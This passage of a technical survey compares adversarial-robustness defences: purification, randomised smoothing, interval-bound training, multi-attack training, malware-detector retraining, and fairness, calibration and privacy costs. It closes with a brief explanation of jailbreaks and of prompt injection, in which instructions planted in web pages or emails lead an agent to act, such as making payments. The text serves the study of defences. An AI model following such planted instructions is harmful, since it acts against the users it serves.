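The BPDA figures are probably too high. When computing gradients, the attack treats the purifier as if it changed nothing, the same shortcut that made other purifiers look strong. Running it for 200 steps on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%, but extra steps cannot correct a misleading gradient. According to *TARO* (2026), a true white-box attack on this type of purifier must differentiate through every update of the purifier's search, which requires second derivatives. *FlowPure* also gives reason for caution about fixed purifiers,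 since its versions without randomness did notably worse under fully adaptive attacks, perhaps because they have no noise to disturb the attacker's gradients. The paper concludes that none of the purifiers it tested was practical against such an attacker.

Hoang and colleagues also compare PurSAMERE's 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure, a figure from *ADBM*. Since *ADBM* describes its attack as using exact gradients, DiffPure seems to have faced the harder test. PurSAMERE also had the advantage of a classifier trained on purified images, so a team that cannot retrain its classifier may not get the same results.

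### Running time

Unlike adversarial training, purification slows down every prediction. The table gives the time to purify one ImageNet picture.

| Method | Seconds per image | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| CRDR compression | 0.015 | Räber and colleagues |
| DBLP | about 0.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| OSCP, an earlier fast purifier | about 0.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| NADD | 1.08 | Nguyen and colleagues |
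| DiffPure | 4.13 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure | about 53 | Huang and colleagues |
| Lee and Kim's method, eight passes | 46.98 | Nguyen and colleagues |

The two times reported for DiffPure differ by a factor of about 13, so times from different papers are not directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues used an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. An operator should time candidate defences on the hardware that will run them.

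PurSAMERE is also likely to be slow. For every image, it computes two gradients at each of 232 noise strengths, with four noise samples per gradient, which requires 1,856 forward and backward passes through the denoising network.

The ResNet-50 classifier alone takes about 0.005 seconds per image, so adding CRDR makes the whole system about four times slower. Processing a million images a day would take 12 or 13 H100 chips running continuously with NADD, and about 540 with Lee and Kim's eight-pass method.

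## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The robustness figures for adversarial training and purification all come from testing with attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A certified defence comes with a method for calculating a radius for each input and a proof that no change smaller than this radius alters the model's answer, even if a future attack produces that change. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

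Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because the calculation may fail to certify some robust inputs, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the two don't belong in one ranking. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, RobustBench's leading model keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 65.5% accuracy for a different defence at the same budget. Either defence could be the more robust, and the comparison would be conclusive only if the certified figure were higher.

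The bounds can be far apart even for a single model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracy under attack that exceeds certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 points. Part of the gap arises because the attack figure covers only inputs that the model got right before the attack, whereas the certified figure covers all inputs and counts abstentions as failures. The attacks were also fairly weak, because the testers had prepared them on another model.

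### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a certified one by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Their procedure certifies an image as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Classify the copies and note the most common label.
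2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64 in the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

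Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies of a picture are labelled "cat". An attacker who alters the picture shifts all the copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues derived the formula by finding the classifier whose "cat" share would fall most after such a shift. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 lowers its "cat" share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. For any other classifier that starts at 90%, the share falls no further, so "cat" remains the majority label for any change smaller than the radius of 0.64.

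The argument holds for any network, whatever its size or design. The vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because any change beyond the radius would fool some classifier with the same vote shares.

CLEVER, the robustness score described earlier, also relied on random samples and failed when a model had steep ramps that the samples missed. Smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. A region so small that the random copies almost never land in it has almost no effect on the vote.

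### The cost of sampling

Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite number of copies can't prove that the probability is 100%. With n copies in full agreement, the 99.9% lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.9 |
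| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ | 2.2 |

Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and extends the largest certified radius by about half. When fewer copies agree, the extra copies add even less. If 90% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes provable defences as often impractical for this reason. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard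 smoothing. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input, so a team adopting it should check how the guarantee accounts for the approximation error.

An operator who only needs the label can use far fewer copies. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, where the model abstained whenever the vote was too close.

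| Copies per prediction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Using 10,000 copies raised accuracy by only four points, because most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on pictures the model would have got wrong anyway. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can't alter the winning label, but an attacker can use one to make the vote so close that the model abstains. If abstentions are sent to human checkers, the attacker could flood them with work.

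### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Developers train the classifier on noisy images to limit the damage, but much of it remains. These are the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
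| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no certified radius can exceed 0.95, however robust the model is. Choosing σ by certified accuracy alone can greatly reduce clean accuracy for little gain. At a radius of 0.5, moving from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.50 raises certified accuracy by one point but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

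On ImageNet, the smoothed ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 75.8% in the controlled comparison described earlier, so the smoothed network was roughly 9, 19 and 32 points less accurate. The two networks came from different training runs, so these gaps are approximate.

### Smoothing with a ready-made denoiser

A team that can't retrain its classifier on noisy images can remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Carlini and colleagues did this with a published diffusion model, the type of model DiffPure uses, and an ordinary classifier, without training either one. For each σ, they found the diffusion step with the matching amount of noise and ran the denoiser once from there. The vote and the radius formula stay the same because the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one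 model.

The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 pictures with 100,000 copies each, and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures with 10,000 copies each.

| σ | Trained on noise: clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Denoiser: clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% |
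| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |

Part of this improvement comes from the classifier, a large model called BEiT. Its clean accuracy is 88.6% undefended, and the defence at σ = 0.25 lowers this by 5.8 points. On CIFAR-10, replacing a classifier pretrained on extra images with a smaller WRN-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. Briefly training the smaller network on denoised pictures raised it to 63.8%.

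The advantage disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3, the denoiser approach certified 13.1% of ImageNet images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds false details when an image is very noisy, and that these details sometimes belong to another class. For the same reason, running their denoiser once worked better than running it through all its steps. A more advanced sampler that adds no randomness later beat the single pass.

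Adding a diffusion model also makes each noisy copy slower to process. On CIFAR-10, an A100 chip processed 825 copies a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. The ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds per image. If each noisy copy takes that long, certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes about four hours.

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the idea to teams without training data. It adapts a text-to-image model to serve as the denoiser for CLIP, a classifier that matches pictures to written descriptions.

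### Training with interval bounds

Smoothing with Gaussian noise directly gives ℓ2 guarantees. For the ℓ∞ norm, developers mostly use interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a tiny network has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The first input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. If one unit computes a = 2x₁ − x₂ and another computes b = x₁ + x₂, then a lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and b between 0.6 and 1.0. Let the lead of "cat" over "dog" be a − b + 0.5. Its lower bound is 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the answer. The answer is still robust, because the lead equals x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which never falls below 0.1 for these inputs. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which require different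 values of x₁.

Such errors build up from layer to layer, so interval bounds are almost useless on an ordinary network. Developers therefore train the network to have tight bounds, by minimising the loss calculated from the bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out how this relates to adversarial training:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

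Adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacks it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting network is accurate but hard to certify. Training on interval bounds alone minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which makes the network easy to certify but much less accurate on clean inputs. The best current methods minimise a weighted average of the two. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

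After training, an exact verifier can certify more inputs than the interval bounds alone. The problem it solves is NP-complete, so hard cases on large networks may take too long to finish.

Published comparisons of these methods need care because developers usually report one setting per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Kaulen and colleagues searched each method's settings automatically and often beat the published results on both measures. Across the full range of trade-offs, recent methods improved on older ones by less than their developers had reported, especially at larger budgets. SABR was generally the best method for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP for strong guarantees.

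### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm on several standard benchmarks. Their method, AD-CERT, combines interval bounds with an adversarially trained teacher network. The certified network learns to give an attacked picture the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher when the network copied the teacher's probabilities than when it copied the teacher's internal features.

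In the ℓ2 norm, the strongest results without random sampling come from networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. CLEVER was an attempt to estimate such a limit by sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most one unit.

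| Data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The exact radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A second ImageNet model, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this type. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%. The improvement is smaller at the smallest radius, where BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy with the help of synthetic training images.

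Smoothing still certifies a larger share of inputs than LipNeXt. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3%, well over twice LipNeXt's figure, and their clean accuracy was 36 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned WRN-28-10 certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5, more than LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 0.42. However, LipNeXt needs no noisy copies, and its guarantee doesn't carry smoothing's 0.1% chance of being wrong. It is therefore better suited to a system that must certify every input as it arrives, if the operator can accept the lower accuracy.

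### Whether a certified radius matches real attacks

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security, partly because attackers need not keep to the certified norm. On a picture with d values, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, well below the usual 8/255. On ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers about 0.3/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also move it far outside any certified radius.

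Once a model is in use, a certificate applies to the input the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If someone changes a picture of a cat until the model labels it and most noisy copies of it "dog", the system will issue a valid certificate for "dog". Cullen and colleagues note that a model that gives the same answer to everything would certify every input. An attacker who can see the certified radii can also use them to guide the search for an adversarial example, so operators should not show the radii to untrusted users.

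Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions. Researchers have widened the range of changes that certificates can cover. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts, changes to a limited number of values, and poisoned training data. These versions reduce the mismatch but don't remove it, because each covers only the changes its designers had in mind.

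The objection is strongest against treating a certificate as evidence that a particular input is safe. It is weaker against certified accuracy as a measure of a model, because testers know the correct labels and start from unaltered pictures. If a model has a certified accuracy of 70% at a given radius, no attack within that radius can push its accuracy on those test pictures below 70%, apart from the small chance that certificates produced by smoothing are wrong. An operator who expects rotations, stickers or rewritten files needs a certificate that covers those changes, or a test with an adaptive attack that uses them.

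## Costs beyond average accuracy

A defence can have good clean and robust accuracy and still be the wrong choice. Those two figures don't measure the extra computation a defence needs, such as longer training, slow purification of inputs, or the noisy copies of each input that smoothing uses. Robust accuracy usually covers only one kind of attack, and both figures are usually averaged over all classes. Neither measures how confident the model is or what it reveals about its training data.

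### Attacks the defence was not built for

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its developer chose, but an attacker may use others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how much protection remains against those other attacks. They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them with eight attacks. Three were the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, one warps the picture, one alters its JPEG coefficients, and three add fog, snow or striped noise. The snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes until the model makes a mistake. Light snow chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

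Their score for each attack is

100 × (model's accuracy, summed over six budgets) / (best accuracy from training against that attack, summed over the same budgets)

A score of 50 therefore means the model is half as accurate under the attack as models prepared for it. The table's last column averages the scores for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six other attacks |
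|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the score against the six other attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Larger ℓ∞ budgets then reduced both. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would pick the 16/255 model, although the ℓ2 model is more accurate on clean images and does much better against the other attacks.

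An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. Papers that use several kinds of attack often also report union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports both measures for WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, using six attacks that none of the networks had trained on.

| Attack | Trained on ℓ1 | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on the worst of the three norms | RAMP (several norms) | Built for natural corruption |
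|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Fog | 41.4% | 48.7% | 44.7% | 42.9% | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| Snow | 22.9% | 26.1% | 32.9% | 35.4% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Stripes | 40.5% | 44.1% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 76.5% |
| Warping | 48.9% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 12.6% |
| JPEG | 48.4% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 55.7% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 46.9% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 49.6% | 50.9% | 42.7% |
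| Union | 12.8% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |

The average accuracies differ by at most about 8 points, but union accuracy ranges from 0% to 26.1%. The network in the last column, which was designed to handle natural corruption, has the highest accuracy against fog and stripes but misclassifies every image under the JPEG attack.

RAMP attacks each training image under two norms and trains on the more harmful version. It also penalises the model for giving different probabilities to the two versions, and mixes in updates from ordinary training. With an 18-layer network, it reached 81.2% clean accuracy, 46.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 44.6% under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A network of the same type trained only against ℓ∞ attacks reached 84.2% clean accuracy and 47.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, so protecting against all three norms lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. Union accuracy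 remains low on harder data. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) improved on two earlier methods but reached only 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100.

Training on more kinds of attack can improve robustness without taking much longer. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and trained it for ten more passes on 21 kinds of attack, picking one kind at each step. Average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. This took about 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours for methods that run all 21 attacks at every step. Their rule for picking the next attack made little difference, since picking at random gave 51.4%. The figures for accuracy under attack are weighted averages, so they do not show how many images the network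 classifies correctly under all 21 attacks.

Purifiers are less specialised to one norm. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, Hoang and colleagues report 42.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 44.3% under ℓ1 and 60.8% under ℓ2, but they do not report union accuracy.

With text, too, protection depends on the kind of change. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on a few kinds of altered message. The filter resisted other attacks of the same kinds but did much worse against some unrelated ones, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

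Attackers can change the input to spam filters, ad blockers and content moderation systems in almost any way they like, so a defence's weakness to other attacks could be the deciding factor in these uses. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard covering nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, is a starting point for comparing image classifiers.

### A malware detector that needs regular retraining

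Malware changes quickly, so a detector trained on old samples gradually misses more of the new ones. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that adapts to new malware. It turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image with an 18-layer network. In each of five months of 2024, they updated the detector using a fixed set of older programs and 500 labelled programs from that month, then tested it on malware from the following month.

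The detector was attacked with PGD, applied to the image, and with MalGuise, which changes the program itself. MalGuise reroutes some of the program's internal calls through added code that does nothing, so the malware still works. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to reroute.

The table shows averages over the five months and three false-alarm rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). The PGD attack has a budget of 8/255.

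| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new programs | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

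Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. The small differences in the MalGuise column are well within the variation between months.

The last defence, MalGuise training on old and new malware, has the lowest MalGuise success rate but is by far the worst choice. It catches 313 of 1,000 undisguised malicious programs, while the undefended detector catches 703. Its success rate looks good because it excludes malware that the detector misses before any attack. Multiplying each detector's detection rate by the share of detections that survive the attack gives a rough estimate of how much disguised malware it would catch: 61% with no defence, 66% with MalGuise training on new malware only, and 30% with training on old and new malware. The estimate is rough because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine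 of their models had detected, which is probably easier to catch than most.

Generating disguised versions of the older malware took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours, even with 30 processes running in parallel. A team that updates its detector once a month could fit this in, but one that updates daily would spend most of each day on it. Li and colleagues recommend training on disguised versions of the new malware only. They also suggest running a PGD-trained and a MalGuise-trained detector side by side and flagging a program if either classifies it as malware. They have not tested this combination, which could raise more false alarms.

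### Uneven losses between classes

Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of road sign and gets 95 of 100 pictures of each kind right. One defence lowers the score for every kind to 90. Another leaves nine kinds at 95 but lowers the score for stop signs to 45. Clean accuracy is 90% with either defence, but a vehicle using the second would misread more than half of stop signs.

Real defences show a milder version of this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The results below are for the two hardest and two easiest classes, converted from error rates. The undefended network had 0% robust accuracy in every class.

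| Class | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Robust accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The defence reduced clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats but only 4.3 on cars, although the training set has equal numbers of pictures of each. It also added the least protection for cats. Over all ten classes, the defended network averaged about 84% clean and 44% robust accuracy, but these averages don't reflect its accuracy on either cats or cars.

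Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes of artificial data, one more spread out than the other. For example, an easy class might centre on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the lowest average error is at −0.34, where the classifier misclassifies about 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard class. If an attacker can move any value by up to 1, the best boundary shifts to 0.24, further into the hard class. On unattacked data, this shift lowers the error to about 1% for the easy class and raises it to 19% for the hard class, but the average error rises by less than 2 percentage points.

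Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found gaps between classes in ordinary models too, and adversarial training tends to widen them. The same classes tend to be weakest across different models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class by how far the probability of the correct label exceeds that of the runner-up. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of 17 defended CIFAR-10 models. The gap between the best and worst classes tended to be wider in more robust models, but part of this may be arithmetic, because doubling every class's score also doubles the gap.

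Developers can give more weight in training to classes whose error is well above average, as Xu and colleagues propose. Whatever the training method, testers should report the clean and robust accuracy of the worst class. The test set needs enough pictures of each class, because an accuracy of 65% measured on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about ±9 points.

Performance on the worst class matters most when one kind of mistake is much more serious than the others, such as missing a pedestrian. Xu and colleagues also warn that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others. Their experiments covered classes of objects, so an operator would have to test the protection for each ethnic group separately.

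### Fog, blur and other natural corruption

Cameras produce blurred, noisy and badly lit pictures even without an attacker. Croce and colleagues say the usual measure of robustness to such flaws is accuracy on artificially corrupted images, averaged over types and severities of corruption. The fog in these images is not chosen to be the worst case, so the test is much easier than the fog attack above.

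A defence that trains a model to ignore small changes may help it handle slight sensor noise, but could also make it miss objects in fog, which reduces contrast. If an object differs from its background by 20 brightness steps and fog cuts the contrast to 30% of its original level, the difference shrinks to 6 steps. A model trained at a budget of 8/255 has learned to ignore changes of up to 8 steps.

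Jiang and Singh measured accuracy on corrupted images for the same CIFAR-10 networks they tested against unseen attacks. Accuracy was 78.2% after ℓ1 training, 77.2% after ℓ2 training, 73.4% after ℓ∞ training and 75.5% for RAMP. Among the networks trained against a single norm, those with higher accuracy on corrupted images had lower union accuracy against unseen attacks. The network built for natural corruption reached 91.1% but had a union accuracy of zero, so high accuracy on corrupted images is not evidence of robustness to attack. Jiang and Singh did not include an undefended network, so their results rank the defences but do not show whether any of them improved accuracy on corrupted images.

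Robustness also depends on the starting model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, using ℓ∞ attacks in training, and tested them on clean images, attacks in three norms, and natural corruption. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best overall, and TRADES generally beat standard adversarial training. When computing time was limited, starting from an adversarially pretrained network worked best.

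According to the same paper, simulated corruption is an imperfect guide to real conditions, though a wider range of simulated types makes it a better one. An operator of outdoor cameras, drones or vehicles should also test the defended and undefended models on real pictures taken in bad weather. The operator should keep the results for each type of corruption separate, because a gain on noise can hide a loss on fog in an average. This cost may not matter for a scanner in a well-lit factory.

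### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

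Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 480 are right, and 400 answers with 60% confidence, of which 280 are right. Its average confidence is 78%, only 2 points above its accuracy of 76%. But it is 10 points too confident in the first group and 10 points too cautious in the second, so its calibration error is 10 points.

Defences can change a model's confidence without changing many of its predicted labels. A high β in TRADES, for example, can make a model less confident. If a hospital has doctors check every scan the model labels with less than 80% confidence, they might then have to check far more scans, even if the model makes no more mistakes.

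Randomised smoothing can also mislead users, because its statistical confidence is about which label would win the vote, not whether that label is correct. In the ImageNet test described earlier, about 30% of the labels were wrong even with 10,000 noisy copies.

Developers can often reduce calibration error by dividing all the model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out images. This doesn't change the predicted labels, but it can mask gradients, so testers should use AutoAttack, which includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

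Calibration could determine which defence is best wherever a person or another system acts on the model's confidence score, as in medical triage or fraud checks. It matters little if the operator uses only the predicted label. Testers should measure calibration on both clean and attacked inputs, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly overconfident on the other.

### What a model reveals about its training data

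In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a model tries to reconstruct what its training data looked like, such as the faces a recognition system was trained to identify. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that several defences against this attack make models easier to fool with adversarial examples.

The table shows results for a 152-layer network trained on FaceScrub, a set of face photographs. Leakage is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0005.

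| Privacy defence | Clean accuracy | Faces reconstructed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 76.9% |

BiDO, MID and TL-DMI are designed to limit how much the model stores about its training images. Across 18 models with these defences or none, accuracy on clean and attacked images predicted leakage closely, with an R² of about 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit).

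Torp and colleagues attribute the link to the features a model uses. A model that recognises people by visible features, such as the shape of a nose, gives an attacker something to reconstruct. A model that relies on faint patterns reveals less, but an attacker can easily change those patterns. Memorising individual pictures seems to matter less. When Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training image, the attack still reconstructed 59.2% of the faces, compared with 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

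To test whether fragile features cause the privacy gain, researchers reversed adversarial training. Their method alters a picture of one person until the model labels it as another, then trains the model to accept the wrong label. They trained ten networks and applied the method to a random half. It cut the share of faces reconstructed from 84% to 6.5%.

This is only indirect evidence that adversarial training harms privacy, because none of the models had been adversarially trained. The perturbation budgets were also tiny. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and at the usual 8/255 every model scored 0%. NegLS combined low leakage with robustness to tiny changes, but it works by disrupting the attacker's search, so a different search might recover more.

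Privacy concerns could rule out a defence for face recognition or medical imaging, especially if the model runs on devices that an attacker can take apart. Before releasing such a model, the developer should run the same inversion attack on the defended and undefended versions to check whether the defence leaks more training data. A classifier trained on public photographs of road signs has little private information to leak.

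## Comparing defences for language models

Tests of image classifiers rely on a perturbation budget and a correct label for every picture, but language models have neither. An attacker can write anything to a chatbot, so no norm separates allowed changes from forbidden ones. A request has many acceptable answers, so someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful. The attacker can also read each reply, rephrase the request and try again for as long as the operator permits.

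### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output the model should refuse to give, such as help making a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads them during the user's task. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools to send messages, change files or make payments.

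A defence against jailbreaks may not help against prompt injection, and vice versa. A jailbreak filter detects dangerous subject matter, so it can miss an injected instruction to do something ordinary, such as make a bank transfer. Defences against injection are usually designed for honest users, so they don't stop a user who wants forbidden information.

### How the defences work

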